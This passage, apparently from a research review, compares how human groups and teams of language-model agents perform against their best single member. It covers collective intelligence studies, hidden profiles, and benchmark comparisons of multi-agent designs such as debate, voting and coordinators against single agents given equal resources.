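But Hong and Page's measure is poor because it treats (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2) as completely different, although these two solvers take the same steps and get stuck in the same places. When a group's members take over from one another, it matters how many different steps they have between them. In the example groups that Thompson prints, the ten best solvers have only 10 different steps, while the ten random ones have 19 of the possible 20. A group gets stuck at a place that is higher than all the places its steps lead to, which happens about one time in 11 with 10 steps and one time in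 20 with 19. The best solvers therefore have nearly twice as many places to get stuck. So variety probably does explain the random group's success in this example.

None of this shows that diverse teams of people outperform able ones. The solvers in the simulation can take only three kinds of step, and Thompson points out that a single solver that checked all 2,000 places would always find the best one.

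### Are some groups generally more intelligent?

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this with a single score for general intelligence. Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, looked for a similar score for groups. In their first study, 40 groups of three worked on five tasks and then played checkers against a computer. The second study had 152 groups of two to five people. The two studies had 699 participants in total.

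The groups' scores on different tasks were positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.28 in the first study. A single factor, which Woolley and colleagues called *c*, accounted for 43% of the variation in the first study and 44% in the second. It also predicted how well the groups played checkers, with a correlation of 0.52. Across both studies, the members' average intelligence predicted *c* only weakly, with a correlation of 0.15, as did that of the most intelligent member, with a correlation of 0.19.

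Three other things were more closely related to *c*. Groups did better if their members were good at judging emotions from photographs of eyes (0.26). Groups with more women also did better (0.23), mostly because the women scored higher on the eyes test. Groups did worse if a few people did most of the talking (−0.41, measured in some of the groups). *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* points out that the eyes test also has weaknesses, since many people score near the maximum.

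The 43% sounds more impressive than it is. Even if five tasks had nothing to do with one another, one factor could account for a fifth of the variation just by matching one of them. The factor was also much more closely related to some tasks than to others. Squaring each task's correlation with *c* gives the share of its variation that *c* accounts for:

| Task in the first study | Correlation with *c* | Share of variation |
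|---|---|---|
| Visual reasoning puzzles | 0.86 | 74% |
| Typing as a group | 0.80 | 64% |
| Planning a shopping trip | 0.66 | 44% |
| Moral reasoning | 0.42 | 18% |
| Brainstorming | 0.38 | 14% |

In *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, Crede and Howardson (2017) reanalysed six samples and also found that the factor explained little of the variation on many tasks. They suspected that some groups hadn't tried very hard. A group that doesn't try will do badly at everything, which makes scores on different tasks rise and fall together even if no general ability exists. Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018) replied in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*.

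Bates and Gupta (2016), in *Smart groups of smart people*, accepted that groups differ in general ability but attributed the differences to the intelligence of their members. In three studies with 312 people, individual intelligence accounted for about 80% of the differences in group intelligence. If they are right, a group's score mostly reflects its members' individual ability, and selecting clever people is a good way to build a clever group.

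*g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021), a review of research up to 2019, supported neither side fully. It found that the collective intelligence factor, *c*, predicted performance on separate tasks with an average correlation of 0.26. The correlation for members' average intelligence was 0.06, but this came from only five samples, and three earlier reviews of group performance had put it at 0.28. About 80% of the studies were too small to detect such correlations reliably. Woolley and her collaborators reproduced the factor every time they tried, but every independent attempt failed at least in part.

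In *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups*, Riedl, Kim and colleagues (2021) analyzed data on 5,279 people in 1,356 groups from 22 studies and found strong support for the disputed general factor of collective intelligence. How members worked together predicted collective intelligence best, followed by individual skill and then group composition. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Collective Intelligence Can Be Predicted and Quantified, New Study Finds* (2021), collaboration was about twice as important as individual skill. Part of this difference may come from how collaboration was measured. If researchers judge collaboration from the same tasks that produce the group's score, it will predict that score better than a test of individual skill taken beforehand.

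Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024), in *High-performing teams*, point out that the dataset also consists entirely of the team's own studies, about half of them unpublished. They tested 85 students in 29 groups and found that two factors fitted the results better than one. They also cite evidence that a single factor works for well-structured tasks such as logic puzzles but not for those involving planning, conflict or creativity. Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025), in *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, now favour a hierarchy with three factors, for memory, attention and reasoning.

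Some groups probably do better than others on a range of structured tasks, partly because of teamwork. It is unsettled how much of the difference comes from members' own ability. But these studies mainly compare groups with other groups, so a group could have the highest *c* in the sample and still do worse than its best member would have done alone.

### Groups that don't share what they know

Sometimes no member could find the right answer alone, but the group has all the facts it needs. Suppose a committee of three is choosing between two candidates, Clara and Dev. Clara has six strengths, and each member knows a different two. Dev has four strengths, and everyone knows all four. Each member thinks Dev is ahead by four to two, but if they pooled their facts, they would see that Clara is ahead by six to four. Psychologists call this a hidden profile.

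In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985), Garold Stasser and William Titus had groups of four students choose among three candidates for student president, one of whom was clearly the best on the full evidence. When everyone had all the facts, 83% of groups chose the best candidate. When the facts were divided among members in a way that hid the best candidate's lead, fewer than a quarter did. Discussion mostly strengthened members' existing preferences.

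Part of the reason is probability. If each person who knows a fact has a 30% chance of mentioning it, a fact that all four members know will come up 76% of the time, but one that only one member knows will come up 30% of the time. People also tend to argue for the candidate they already prefer, so a member who favours Dev has little reason to bring up Clara's strengths. Stasser and colleagues later found that groups shared more of the facts known to only one member when they knew who was the expert on what. Researchers have since run hidden profile tests on language models.

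About two thirds of the students who had all the facts picked the best candidate before any discussion, so one person with the full file was far more reliable than a group of four who each had only part of it. Discussion raised the share to 83% in groups where everyone had full information. But when the facts were divided, no one person had them all, and adding people to the discussion didn't fix that.

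Natalia Vélez and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Humans Overcome Individual Computational Limitations by Working Together?*, suggest thinking of each human mind as one computer in a network. People rarely think alone, and they can overcome the limits of one brain by dividing computation among themselves and using skills that others have passed on. Vélez and colleagues ask when sharing is worth the effort and what kinds of institutions make it easier. Their paper proposes a way to study these questions but doesn't measure the size of the gains.

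The comparison with computer networks suggests a remedy for hidden profiles. Engineers decide in advance which records the computers send one another. A committee could likewise ask each member to read out every fact on their list before anyone names a favourite, much as the recorder on a navy ship repeats every bearing aloud.

### What it takes to beat the best member

In all these cases, the group can beat its best member only if the others add something that person lacks. They may make different mistakes, take different steps or know different facts. The jury theorem and the averaging formula both fail when everyone makes the same errors, and a group of copies of Ava does no better than Ava alone.

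The group also has to use what its members contribute. If an expert is far ahead, equal votes can waste the expert's knowledge, as they did on the jury with one juror at 90%. A good answer helps only if the others recognise it. Suppose five people each have a 40% chance of solving a puzzle. If the right answer is obvious once someone proposes it, the group solves the puzzle 92% of the time. But if the same five people have to vote, and everyone who is wrong gives the same wrong answer, the majority is right only 32% of the time.

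Finally, the gain has to justify the extra working hours, since five people solving a puzzle together use five times as many hours as one person working alone.

One person can replace some of what the others contribute. Someone with all the committee's facts doesn't need the committee to find Clara's strengths, and a solver with all 20 step sizes doesn't need nine others. But it is harder for one person to make independent errors. Someone who guesses the number of sweets 25 times will probably repeat much of the same mistake, which a second person might not make.

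## When do several separate contexts serve a language model better than one?

Several contexts serve a language model better than one when a single context would be too cluttered for the model to use well and short messages can carry what each context needs from the others. Members of a human group differ in what they know and in the mistakes they make, but copies of one model share the same training, so their contexts differ mainly in the text they contain. The benefit of separate contexts therefore depends a lot on how well the model reads that text.

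### What a message cannot add

Tran and Kiela base their case for single agents on the data processing inequality: a message *M* written from a context *C* can't carry more information about the answer *Y* than *C* does. To see why, count what *C* and *M* together reveal about *Y* in either order:

I(*Y*;*C*,*M*) = I(*Y*;*C*) + I(*Y*;*M*|*C*)

I(*Y*;*C*,*M*) = I(*Y*;*M*) + I(*Y*;*C*|*M*)

The last term of the first line is zero, because someone who already has *C* learns nothing more about the answer from a message that depends only on *C*. The last term of the second line can't be negative. So I(*Y*;*C*) is at least as large as I(*Y*;*M*), and the difference is the information about the answer that the message left out. An ideal reader of *C* therefore does at least as well as a team that relies on *M*.

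Real models overlook things, especially in long or noisy texts. Let *C*′ be the part of the context that the model takes in. The inequality implies that *C* is at least as informative as either *C*′ or *M*, but it doesn't determine which of *C*′ and *M* is more informative. Suppose a question has two equally likely answers. If a model overlooks so much of the full context that it is right only 80% of the time, it gets about 0.28 bits about the answer. If a message lets its reader be right 90% of the time, it carries about 0.53 bits, so the team does better than the single model.

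But if the agent writing that message reads the whole context as badly as the single agent does, the message depends on *C*′, and the inequality again favours the single agent. The team gains only if each member has an easier reading task, such as ten pages of a hundred-page file. Tran and Kiela assume this advantage without explaining it, because their formal argument lets the team compute its messages from *C* itself.

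### Tests at equal budgets

Tran and Kiela compared a single agent with five kinds of team on questions that require combining several facts, with the same cap on total thinking tokens for each. They tested four models, two with open weights and two from Google's Gemini 2.5 family. In the sequential team, a planner splits the question into steps, workers take the steps in turn, and another agent writes the answer. In the debate team, two agents answer, criticise each other and revise, and a judge picks a winner. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers over all models and both sets of questions.

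| Cap on thinking tokens | Single agent | Sequential team | Debate team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 37.0 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 37.6 | 38.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 38.8 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 38.9 | 40.3 |
| 5,000 | 42.7 | 38.6 | 42.0 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 42.0 |

The teams lead only with a cap of 100 tokens, which is too few for either the teams or the single agent to reason usefully. Part of that lead probably comes from exceeding the cap, which Gemini does not strictly enforce. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the reported number of thinking tokens was about 300 for the sequential team and 84 for the single agent. On the two open models, which kept to the cap, the teams led by only about 2 points on average.

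The near-tie between the single agent and debate at 10,000 tokens is also misleading, because neither side used its full allowance. On the open model Qwen3-30B, the single agent used about 1,400 tokens on average and the debaters about 4,300. Debate won clearly in one case, raising Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on the harder questions from 41.9% to 47.0% with a cap of 5,000 tokens. But a single agent told to compare several interpretations before answering reached 45.5%, so much of the gain may have come from thinking longer. With no cap, the newest model tested, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 49.1% alone and 48.9% as a sequential team.

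Their error analysis suggests that the sequential team considers more possible answers, while the single agent keeps closer to the question. On 1,175 questions, using Gemini 2.5 Flash with a cap of 1,000 tokens, the single agent alone was right 124 times and the team alone 72 times. When only the team was right, its reasoning had covered about twice as many people, places and other candidates as the single agent's. When only the single agent was right, the team's reasoning had usually drifted off the question. In 23 of those 124 cases, the right answer appeared in the team's reasoning but not in its final answer.

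The prompts contained the question but no documents, so the single agent's context never became very full. To see what happens when a model can't use its context well, Tran and Kiela damaged the text. When they replaced 30% of its tokens at random, the single agent still scored higher than the sequential team, 24.3% to 21.7%. When they replaced 70%, the team scored higher, 22.5% to 20.0%. The team also led slightly when they masked 70% of the words, but not when they deleted 70% or added up to 30 irrelevant sentences.

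These results fit the prediction, but Tran and Kiela used an unusual kind of damage. They corrupted the model's own reasoning after it had finished thinking and left the question intact. A team may cope better with this because each worker writes a fresh message after its damaged reasoning, so the next worker starts with clean text. A long contract full of irrelevant clauses is a different problem. The test most like it was the one with added sentences, and the team never came out ahead there.

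### Clutter against lost information

Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?*, express the trade-off as a formula. One agent finishes with context *C* and sends a relay message *M* to the next agent, which has its own instructions *X* and has to find *Y*. They score the message by

I(*C*;*M*) − β × I(*M*;*Y*|*X*),

where a lower score is better. The first term measures how much of the old context the message carries, and the second how much of that helps the next agent. The single agent corresponds to a message that contains all of *C*. Subtracting the team's score from the single agent's gives the team's gain:

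gain = H(*C*|*M*) − β × Δ, where Δ = I(*C*;*Y*|*X*) − I(*M*;*Y*|*X*).

H(*C*|*M*) is everything the message leaves out, and Δ is the part of it the next agent needed. The weight β stands for the model's capability. A stronger model can find relevant information among irrelevant material, so it gains less when the irrelevant material is removed and loses more when relevant information is missing.

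Suppose the old context holds 10,000 bits, and the message leaves out 9,800 of them, including 50 that were needed. The team gains if β is below 196. The needed information left out can't exceed everything left out, so the formula predicts a loss only if β is greater than 1. Clutter doesn't harm an ideal reader, so β is infinitely large and Tran and Kiela's conclusion follows again. The formula also assumes that leaving out any bit is a benefit, and it measures the gain in bits, which don't translate directly into correct answers.

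Yu and colleagues made 18 comparisons, using three models and five sets of tasks, one of which they scored in two ways. They compared the team of agents mainly with a single agent that followed the same plan but kept everything in one context. The researchers also judged from the structure of each task whether a short message between agents could be enough. In ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, one agent finds an egg and the other only needs to know where it is. In WorkBench, a set of office jobs, the agent that acts needs exact names, dates and record numbers from the agent that looked them up.

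In the table, the first number in each cell is the team's lead over the single agent with the same plan. The second is its lead over a single agent that was free to work in its own way. Both are in percentage points.

| Task | Short message enough? | Qwen2.5-7B (weak) | GPT-4o-mini (medium) | Qwen3.5-27B (strong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | yes | +19.4 / 0.0 | +15.7 / −1.5 | +2.3 / −6.0 |
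| WideSearch (filling in tables) | yes | +7.9 / +11.4 | +6.3 / +14.1 | +2.8 / +2.6 |
| TravelPlanner, common sense | yes | +1.1 / +1.1 | +18.3 / +10.0 | +2.8 / +4.4 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | no | +8.0 / +5.0 | +8.6 / −5.0 | −0.3 / +0.3 |
| WorkBench | no | −0.5 / −3.4 | −8.6 / −6.2 | −1.4 / −3.4 |
| TravelPlanner, hard constraints | no | +1.7 / +1.7 | +16.1 / +11.6 | −23.3 / −17.7 |

The team beat the single agent with the same plan in 13 of the 18 comparisons, including all nine where a short message should be enough. Some of these leads are tiny, such as the +1.1 on TravelPlanner, which is two trips out of 180. This comparison isolates the effect of splitting the context, the subject of the formula.

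A developer choosing between one agent and a team should compare the team with a single agent that doesn't have to follow the team's plan. In that comparison, the team led in 10 cases, tied in one and trailed in seven. In ALFWorld, the strong model succeeded 99.3% of the time as a single agent without the plan, 93.3% as a team, and 91.0% as a single agent with the team's plan. So the plan lowered the success rate, and splitting the context made up for only part of the loss.

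One WorkBench task shows how agents can lose information when they pass messages. On Thursday 30 November, the user asks for a task with a deadline of "next Friday", and the correct date is 8 December. On the strong model, the agent that reads the data took the phrase to mean 1 December and passed on only that date. The agent that creates the task never saw the words "next Friday", so it couldn't notice the mistake. A single agent on the same model still had the phrase in its context when it created the task, and chose the right date.

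On TravelPlanner, the large loss on hard constraints is partly due to how Yu and colleagues built the team, because they didn't tell the workers the total budget. On one trip with a $1,400 limit, the strong model's team planned to spend $1,599, while the single agent with the same plan could see the limit and kept to it. Adding the limit to every worker's instructions would have barely lengthened them, although the workers would still have had to agree on how to divide the money.

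### Is the weight on capability measured?

Yu and colleagues call β a qualitative parameter, and they didn't measure it. They say they assigned the difficulty of writing a good message by analysing the tasks. Their evidence that β rises with capability is that the team's gains tend to shrink or reverse on stronger models, which is the pattern β is supposed to explain.

The pattern also fits the formula only loosely. If a message loses nothing relevant, Δ is zero and β drops out, so under the formula the gain shouldn't depend on capability. But in ALFWorld, where Yu and colleagues expected almost no loss, the gain fell from 19.4 points on the weak model to 2.3 on the strong one. A strong model probably loses fewer points to clutter, but the formula gives clutter the same weight for every model. On WorkBench the medium model lost the most, whereas the strong model should have lost the most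 if the weight rises with capability.

Yu and colleagues came closer to a direct test in another experiment, where they deliberately removed needed details from the messages. In ALFWorld, scores fell by 1.5 points each for the weak and medium models and by 5.2 for the strong model, as a rising β predicts. The pattern reversed in WebShop, where the medium model lost 7.8 points and the strong model only 1.0. The small loss on ALFWorld is also surprising because the missing details included the object's location, the main thing the message was meant to convey. Without them, the weak model's team still succeeded 53% of the time, compared with 17% for the single agent with the same plan. Most of the team's advantage there seems to have come from giving the second agent a fresh context.

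To measure β, researchers could test each model with irrelevant text added and again with relevant text removed, and record how much its accuracy falls each time. They could then use the ratio of the two drops to predict the result on a new task before running it. Until someone does this, the formula is a sensible way to think about what a message should contain, but developers can't use it to predict whether a particular team will beat a particular agent.

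### When the evidence is divided

The comparisons so far assume that one agent could have had the whole context. *PACE* asks when communication can add information at all, and proves that the agents must first hold different evidence. If *X*<sub>shared</sub> is what everyone has and *X*<sub>1</sub>, …, *X*<sub>K</sub> are the parts that only one agent has, then communication can add information about *Y* only if

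I(*Y*; *X*<sub>1</sub>, …, *X*<sub>K</sub> | *X*<sub>shared</sub>) > 0.

If every agent has the same prompt, the left side is zero. The agents write their messages from the prompt and some random choices, so even a perfect reader can't learn more about the answer from the whole conversation than from the prompt.

The condition applies to all the private evidence taken together. Suppose three agents each hold one random bit, 0 or 1, and must determine whether the sum is odd. Sharing only two of the bits doesn't help, because the third is equally likely to make the sum odd or even, but sharing all three gives the answer. A designer who tested only whether each pair of agents benefited from sharing would wrongly conclude that none of them needed to communicate.

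Divided evidence is necessary for this kind of gain but not sufficient. The agents must also share what they know and combine it correctly, which human groups often fail to do in hidden-profile tasks.

The proof also covers only information, not computation. The number 8,051 contains all the information needed to find its factors, but two people who look at it for a minute are more likely to find 83 × 97 than one person. A language model can also get more from the same prompt with extra computation. Agents that talk to one another are one way to provide it, but the model could instead think for longer, or answer several times and take a majority vote.

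When everyone has the same evidence, whether talking helps depends partly on who persuades whom. *PACE* describes this with a simple model. In each round, a wrong agent becomes right with probability *a*, and a right agent becomes wrong with probability *b*. Discussion then lowers the average accuracy if it starts above

*a* / (*a* + *b*).

If *a* is 30% and *b* is 10%, the threshold is 75%. Agents that start at 60% rise to 66% after one round, while agents that start at 85% fall to 81%. These figures depend on *a* and *b* staying the same however many of the other agents are right, which is unlikely in a real discussion. Still, they give one reason why discussion could help weak models and hurt strong ones, even when contexts are uncluttered and no messages are lost.

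### Merging a team into one agent

If a team's members have the same evidence and underlying model, a developer may be able to merge them into one agent. This works in principle because an agent with the full context can write any message the members would have written from it. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (Li, 2026) gives conditions for merging them in practice by turning each agent's role into a skill. A skill has a short description, which the model uses to choose it, and instructions for carrying it out.

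Li sets three conditions for merging several agents into one: their exchanges can be put in order without losing information, no agent keeps anything private, and all the agents run on the same model. A chain of specialists meets these conditions, and so does a writer who revises after a critic comments. A debate doesn't, because the merged agent would know both sides' private reasoning. A vote among independent samples doesn't either, because the merged agent would have seen the first answer before giving the second.

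Li merged each of three teams of GPT-4o-mini agents into a single agent. For example, one team split a maths problem into steps, solved it and checked the result, and the merged agent did all of this in one call to the model, with a section for each job. On average the merged agents used 53.7% fewer tokens and took 49.5% less time, mostly because the same text didn't have to be sent to three or four agents. Accuracy fell from 94% to 92% on maths problems and rose from 84% to 88% on questions that combine several facts. On programming tasks the team and the merged agent both scored 100%, but that test checked only whether the code had valid syntax.

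These agents had only three or four skills. To test larger numbers, Li built artificial libraries of 5 to 200 skills and asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to pick the right skill for each request. They chose correctly more than 90% of the time with up to 20 skills, but only about 20% of the time with 200. Li compares the fall to a phase transition, but the curve Li fitted for GPT-4o-mini falls more gradually than that suggests, to about 72% with 50 skills and 45% with 100.

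Similar skills caused many of the errors. Both models always chose correctly from 20 clearly different skills, but accuracy fell by 18 to 30 points when Li instead used ten pairs of similar skills, such as adding numbers and averaging them. The low score with 200 skills may be partly an artefact of this similarity. Li's library had five skills in each of 40 categories, so an agent that always found the right category and then guessed would also score 20%. If some of those five skills do nearly the same job, choosing the wrong one may not matter much.

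With 60 to 120 skills, sorting them into groups and having the model choose a group first, then a skill within it, raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from about 45% to about 84% and GPT-4o's from about 63% to 72%. A team of 200 specialists has the same problem, because something has to choose among them, and that choice may be just as hard. Li tested only how well the models chose, so the experiment doesn't show how often a wrong choice would have spoiled the final result.

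### A million steps without a mistake

Long tasks give another reason to divide the work. If each step goes wrong with probability ε, and one mistake ruins everything, the chance of finishing *n* steps is

(1 − ε)<sup>*n*</sup>.

An agent with a 1% error rate per step has a 37% chance of finishing 100 steps and a 0.7% chance of finishing 500. To have an even chance of finishing a million steps, it would need an error rate of about one in 1.4 million. A single long context can raise the error rate, because the agent's old work accumulates there and may distract it from the next step.

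*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) reports a system that solved the Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks without making a mistake. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for 20 disks takes 1,048,575 moves. The paper cites earlier experiments in which leading reasoning models usually solved the puzzle with five or six disks but failed almost completely as more disks were added.

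Their system gives each move to a fresh agent that sees only what it needs for that move. Several agents propose the same move independently, and the system accepts the first proposal to get *k* votes ahead of every other. If each agent is right with probability *p* and all the wrong agents make the same mistake, the vote is right with probability

*p*<sup>*k*</sup> / (*p*<sup>*k*</sup> + (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>).

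When *p* is 99%, requiring a lead of two votes cuts the error rate per move to about 1 in 10,000, and a lead of three cuts it to about 1 in a million. Over a million moves, a lead of three gives a 36% chance of a perfect solution, and a lead of four gives 99%. With a lead of four, the system needs about four proposals per move on average, so it uses about four times as much compute as a single unchecked run. Voting on complete solutions would almost always fail, because hardly any run would contain a million correct moves.

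The formula assumes independent errors. If a wrong move is the model's most likely answer in even one of the million positions, more votes make that mistake more certain. Meyerson and colleagues try to reduce this risk by discarding answers with signs that the reasoning may have gone wrong, such as bad formatting.

Critics could object that a short program can solve the puzzle and that most real tasks tolerate a few errors. Meyerson and colleagues reply that they wanted to test how far a language model can carry out steps reliably, and that some safety-critical systems can't tolerate any errors. Both replies are fair, but the puzzle is unusually easy to divide. Someone has already defined the steps, and the position of 20 disks on three pegs fits in 32 bits, so in Yu and colleagues' terms, a very short message loses nothing. A programmer halfway through a large project would have far more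 to pass on, but could also test the program and go back to fix a mistake, so errors needn't accumulate as the formula predicts.

Meyerson and colleagues call their result a "multi-agent advantage" over a single agent that writes the whole solution in one go. But a single agent could instead save the current position to a file after each move, clear its context, and take several samples before the next move, which would make it almost the same as their system. The result is good evidence that fresh contexts and frequent checks help, whether we count the system as one agent or many.

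Recursive language models use a related idea for long texts. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) keep the text outside the model's context and let the model write code to search it, cut it into pieces, and call itself on some of them. The main context can then hold the results of these calls instead of the whole text. Each call has its own memory and sends back a message, so by the definitions used here the model creates a small team as it works.

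This arrangement avoids one weakness of relay messages. If a summary leaves something out, the model can look for it in the original text. In the WorkBench example, an agent could have searched the request for "next Friday", but only if it suspected the date was wrong. Every extra search also uses tokens and time.

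## Do teams of language models beat one model given the same resources?

Usually they don't, at least in accuracy. Teams often beat a single run of the same model, but most of that lead disappears when the single model gets the same resources. The clearest exceptions are tasks that agents can split up and research separately, although even there the resources were less equal than they look.

### What a fair comparison holds equal

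If five copies of a model debate a question for three rounds, they make 15 calls to the model, while a single run makes one. If the debate does better, the discussion may have helped, or five tries may just be better than one. A fairer comparison is with a majority vote over several answers sampled from one model.

Even 15 votes would cost less than this debate, because debaters also read one another's messages. *PACE* gives a formula for the number of votes that use as many tokens as a debate between *K* agents over *T* rounds:

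*KT* + (*T* − 1) × *K*(*K* − 1) × *r*,

where *r* is the share of a sample's tokens that the model writes, the rest being the prompt. The first term counts the calls. The second counts the messages, since each agent reads *K* − 1 of them in every round after the first. If the prompt and the answer are 300 tokens each, *r* is one half, and the debate costs as much as 15 + 20 = 35 independent answers.

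*PACE* lists six resources for researchers to record: total tokens, thinking tokens, money, elapsed time, the number of independent samples, and calls to outside tools or checkers. Researchers can rarely match all six at once. For example, 35 votes can run at the same time, but each round of a debate has to wait for the previous one to finish. Researchers should therefore say before the test which resources they will match.

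The team and the single model don't always need exactly equal amounts of the chosen resource. To show that a team is better, a study must give the single model at least as much as the team. A study can show that the team isn't better by finding a single model that does as well with the same amount or less.

### Voting accounts for most of debate's gain

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) compared debate between copies of a model with a vote on their initial answers. Five copies of a small model answered questions from seven test sets, on subjects from arithmetic to medicine, then read one another's answers and revised their own. Averaged over two models, a single run was right 67.0% of the time, a vote on the five initial answers 74.7%, and two rounds of debate 71.5%.

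Debate beat a single run by 4.5 percentage points but trailed the vote by 3.1, although the vote used only the debaters' opening answers and so took less computation. Accuracy fell to 69.1% when the debate ran for five rounds instead of two. When a central agent merged all the debaters' answers in each round, accuracy after two rounds was 63.2%, lower than a single run's.

Much of the vote's lead comes from the arithmetic questions, on which the model Qwen2.5-7B scored 99% with voting, 76% after debate and 81% in a single run. Without arithmetic, the vote's average lead over debate shrinks to about 1 point. Debate scored higher than the vote in 6 of the 14 combinations of model and test set, but it used more resources, so those cases don't show that debating helped.

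Choi and colleagues explain the result with a model in which an agent's belief works like a bag of marbles. Each marble stands for an answer, and the agent answers by drawing one at random. When it hears another agent's answer, it adds a marble of that kind. Suppose every bag holds six right marbles and four wrong ones. An agent that listens to one other has a 60% chance of hearing the right answer, which raises its share of right marbles to 7 in 11, or 64%. It has a 40% chance of hearing a wrong one, which lowers the share to 6 in 11, or 55%. The average of these outcomes, weighted by their chances, is still 60%. The share of right marbles is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value always equals its present value, so debate in this model doesn't make agents more accurate on average.

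The agents in this model count answers and ignore arguments. If right arguments were more persuasive than wrong ones, debate would raise accuracy. Choi and colleagues got better results when they changed the debate to give right answers more influence. The model also doesn't explain Qwen's arithmetic results, where debate left the agents less accurate than a single run.

### Which tasks gain from a team

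The largest controlled comparison is by Kim and colleagues, who first posted it in December 2025 with 180 configurations and later enlarged it to 260. A configuration is one model in one arrangement on one set of tasks. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, six sets of tasks and five arrangements:

- a single agent;
- an independent team, whose agents work separately before a final step joins their outputs together without comparing them or taking a vote;
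- a centralised team, in which a coordinator hands out the work and checks the results;
- a decentralised team, in which every agent debates with every other;
- a hybrid, which has a coordinator and some direct exchange between agents.

The table gives the single agent's average success rate and the relative change for two kinds of team. A change of +80.8%, for example, means a rise from 34.9% to 63.1%.

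| Task | Single agent | Centralised team | Independent team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis (Finance-Agent) | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research (BrowseComp-Plus) | 31.8% | +0.2% | −35% |
| Command-line jobs (Terminal-Bench) | 34.4% | −19.2% | +1.7% |
| Office jobs (WorkBench) | 62.9% | −1.2% | −11% |
| Software repair (SWE-bench Verified) | 52.2% | −3.1% | −14.9% |
| Crafting in Minecraft (PlanCraft) | 56.8% | −50.3% | −70.0% |

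Decentralised teams did best on web research (+9.2%) and office jobs (+5.6%). Averaged over all teams and tasks, the change was −0.3%.

Financial analysis gained the most because its sources can be studied separately. One agent researched regulation and news, another read company filings, a third assessed the effects on the business, and the coordinator combined their findings. The single agent went through the sources one after another and studied none of them in depth.

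Crafting has no such parts. A single agent makes a wall of diorite, a kind of stone, in three turns by looking up the recipe, placing the blocks and crafting the wall. The centralised team had one agent research the recipe and another check the inventory, although the lookup is instant and every agent could already see the inventory. The team used much of its budget on messages about the job.

Kim and colleagues say that they matched the total reasoning budget, but they actually matched the maximum number of iterations, and their efficiency figures imply that teams used more tokens. The single agent and the centralised team both succeeded about 46% of the time, but the single agent had about three times as many successes per token, so the team must have used about three times as many tokens. This makes the teams' losses on crafting more convincing, since they lost despite using more tokens.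 The gain on financial analysis is less certain, because a single agent with three times the tokens might have closed part of the gap. A 28-point gain is large enough that some of it would probably remain.

### The 45% rule

The best predictor of whether a team helped was how well the single agent did. Once the single agent's success rate passed about 45%, adding agents usually stopped helping. This rule was right for 15 of 16 combinations of model and task on software repair and command-line jobs. In the journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, Kim, Gu and colleagues call it a practical selection rule, not a universal scaling principle.

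That description is sensible because the averages already contain exceptions. Decentralised teams gained on office jobs, where the single agent succeeded 63% of the time, and centralised teams lost on command-line jobs, where it succeeded 34% of the time. The pattern is also partly arithmetic, because a team can improve on an agent that succeeds 80% of the time by at most a quarter. Chance could also contribute, since the two newest sets had only 20 tasks per configuration. A lucky run by the single agent would raise its success rate and make the team look worse by comparison.

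The rule depends on the task as much as on the model. A stronger model may score above the 45% threshold on today's financial questions but could fall below it on harder ones.

### Errors and predictions

Kim and colleagues also measured how far errors spread in each arrangement by estimating, from records of the runs, how much extra work the failures caused. Setting the single agent at 1, they give factors of 4.4 for centralised teams, 5.1 for hybrids, 7.8 for decentralised teams and 17.2 for independent ones. The differences in failure rates were much smaller. Teams failed about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as the single agent, with independent teams failing 63% of the time on average and the single agent 53%. The order of the factors makes sense, because a coordinator can catch a mistake before it reaches the final answer, while an independent team has nobody to do so.

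They then fitted an equation that predicts success from features of the model, the task and the team. It explained about 37% of the variation in success on configurations left out of the fitting (R² = 0.373). A simpler equation, using only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents, reached an R² of 0.360, so the detailed measures of coordination added very little. Still, the full equation picked the best of the five arrangements in 87% of held-out cases, compared with 20% for a random guess. But those cases came from the same six sets of tasks, and predictions of success rates were much less reliable when a whole set was left out of the fitting. A developer with a new kind of job would do better to run a small trial than to rely on the equation.

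### Can software design a better team?

The teams in these tests may have been badly designed. Several research groups have built systems that design a team automatically, either for each question or by trying many designs on practice tasks. *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested six of these systems against a vote of five samples, using four models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The tasks were hard science questions, advanced mathematics, software repair and web research. The vote was usually more accurate and often cost less than a tenth as much. The designs included agents with different titles doing the same job, and many amounted to little more than a vote.

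One of the six systems, MAS-Orchestra, uses a coordinator trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises a task and learns from rewards. It also often cost about ten times as much as the vote, for negligible gains. This is only weak evidence against trained teams in general, because the training covered the coordinator's choices and not how the other agents work together.

Teams did gain clearly on the advanced mathematics questions, but only with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Jwalapuram and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain level of ability to make use of a complicated team. This can still be consistent with the 45% rule, under which strong single agents gain least, if teams help most when the model is capable but the task is still hard for it.

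To check whether the results were due to the tasks, Jwalapuram and colleagues built a task that should suit a team. Each of its 588 problems contains a month of share prices for several companies and a list of investors' trades. The system must work out when each investor could first, or last, have reached a target profit or loss, and which investor wins. Each investor's dates can be worked out independently, so agents can work in parallel, each with only the prices it needs.

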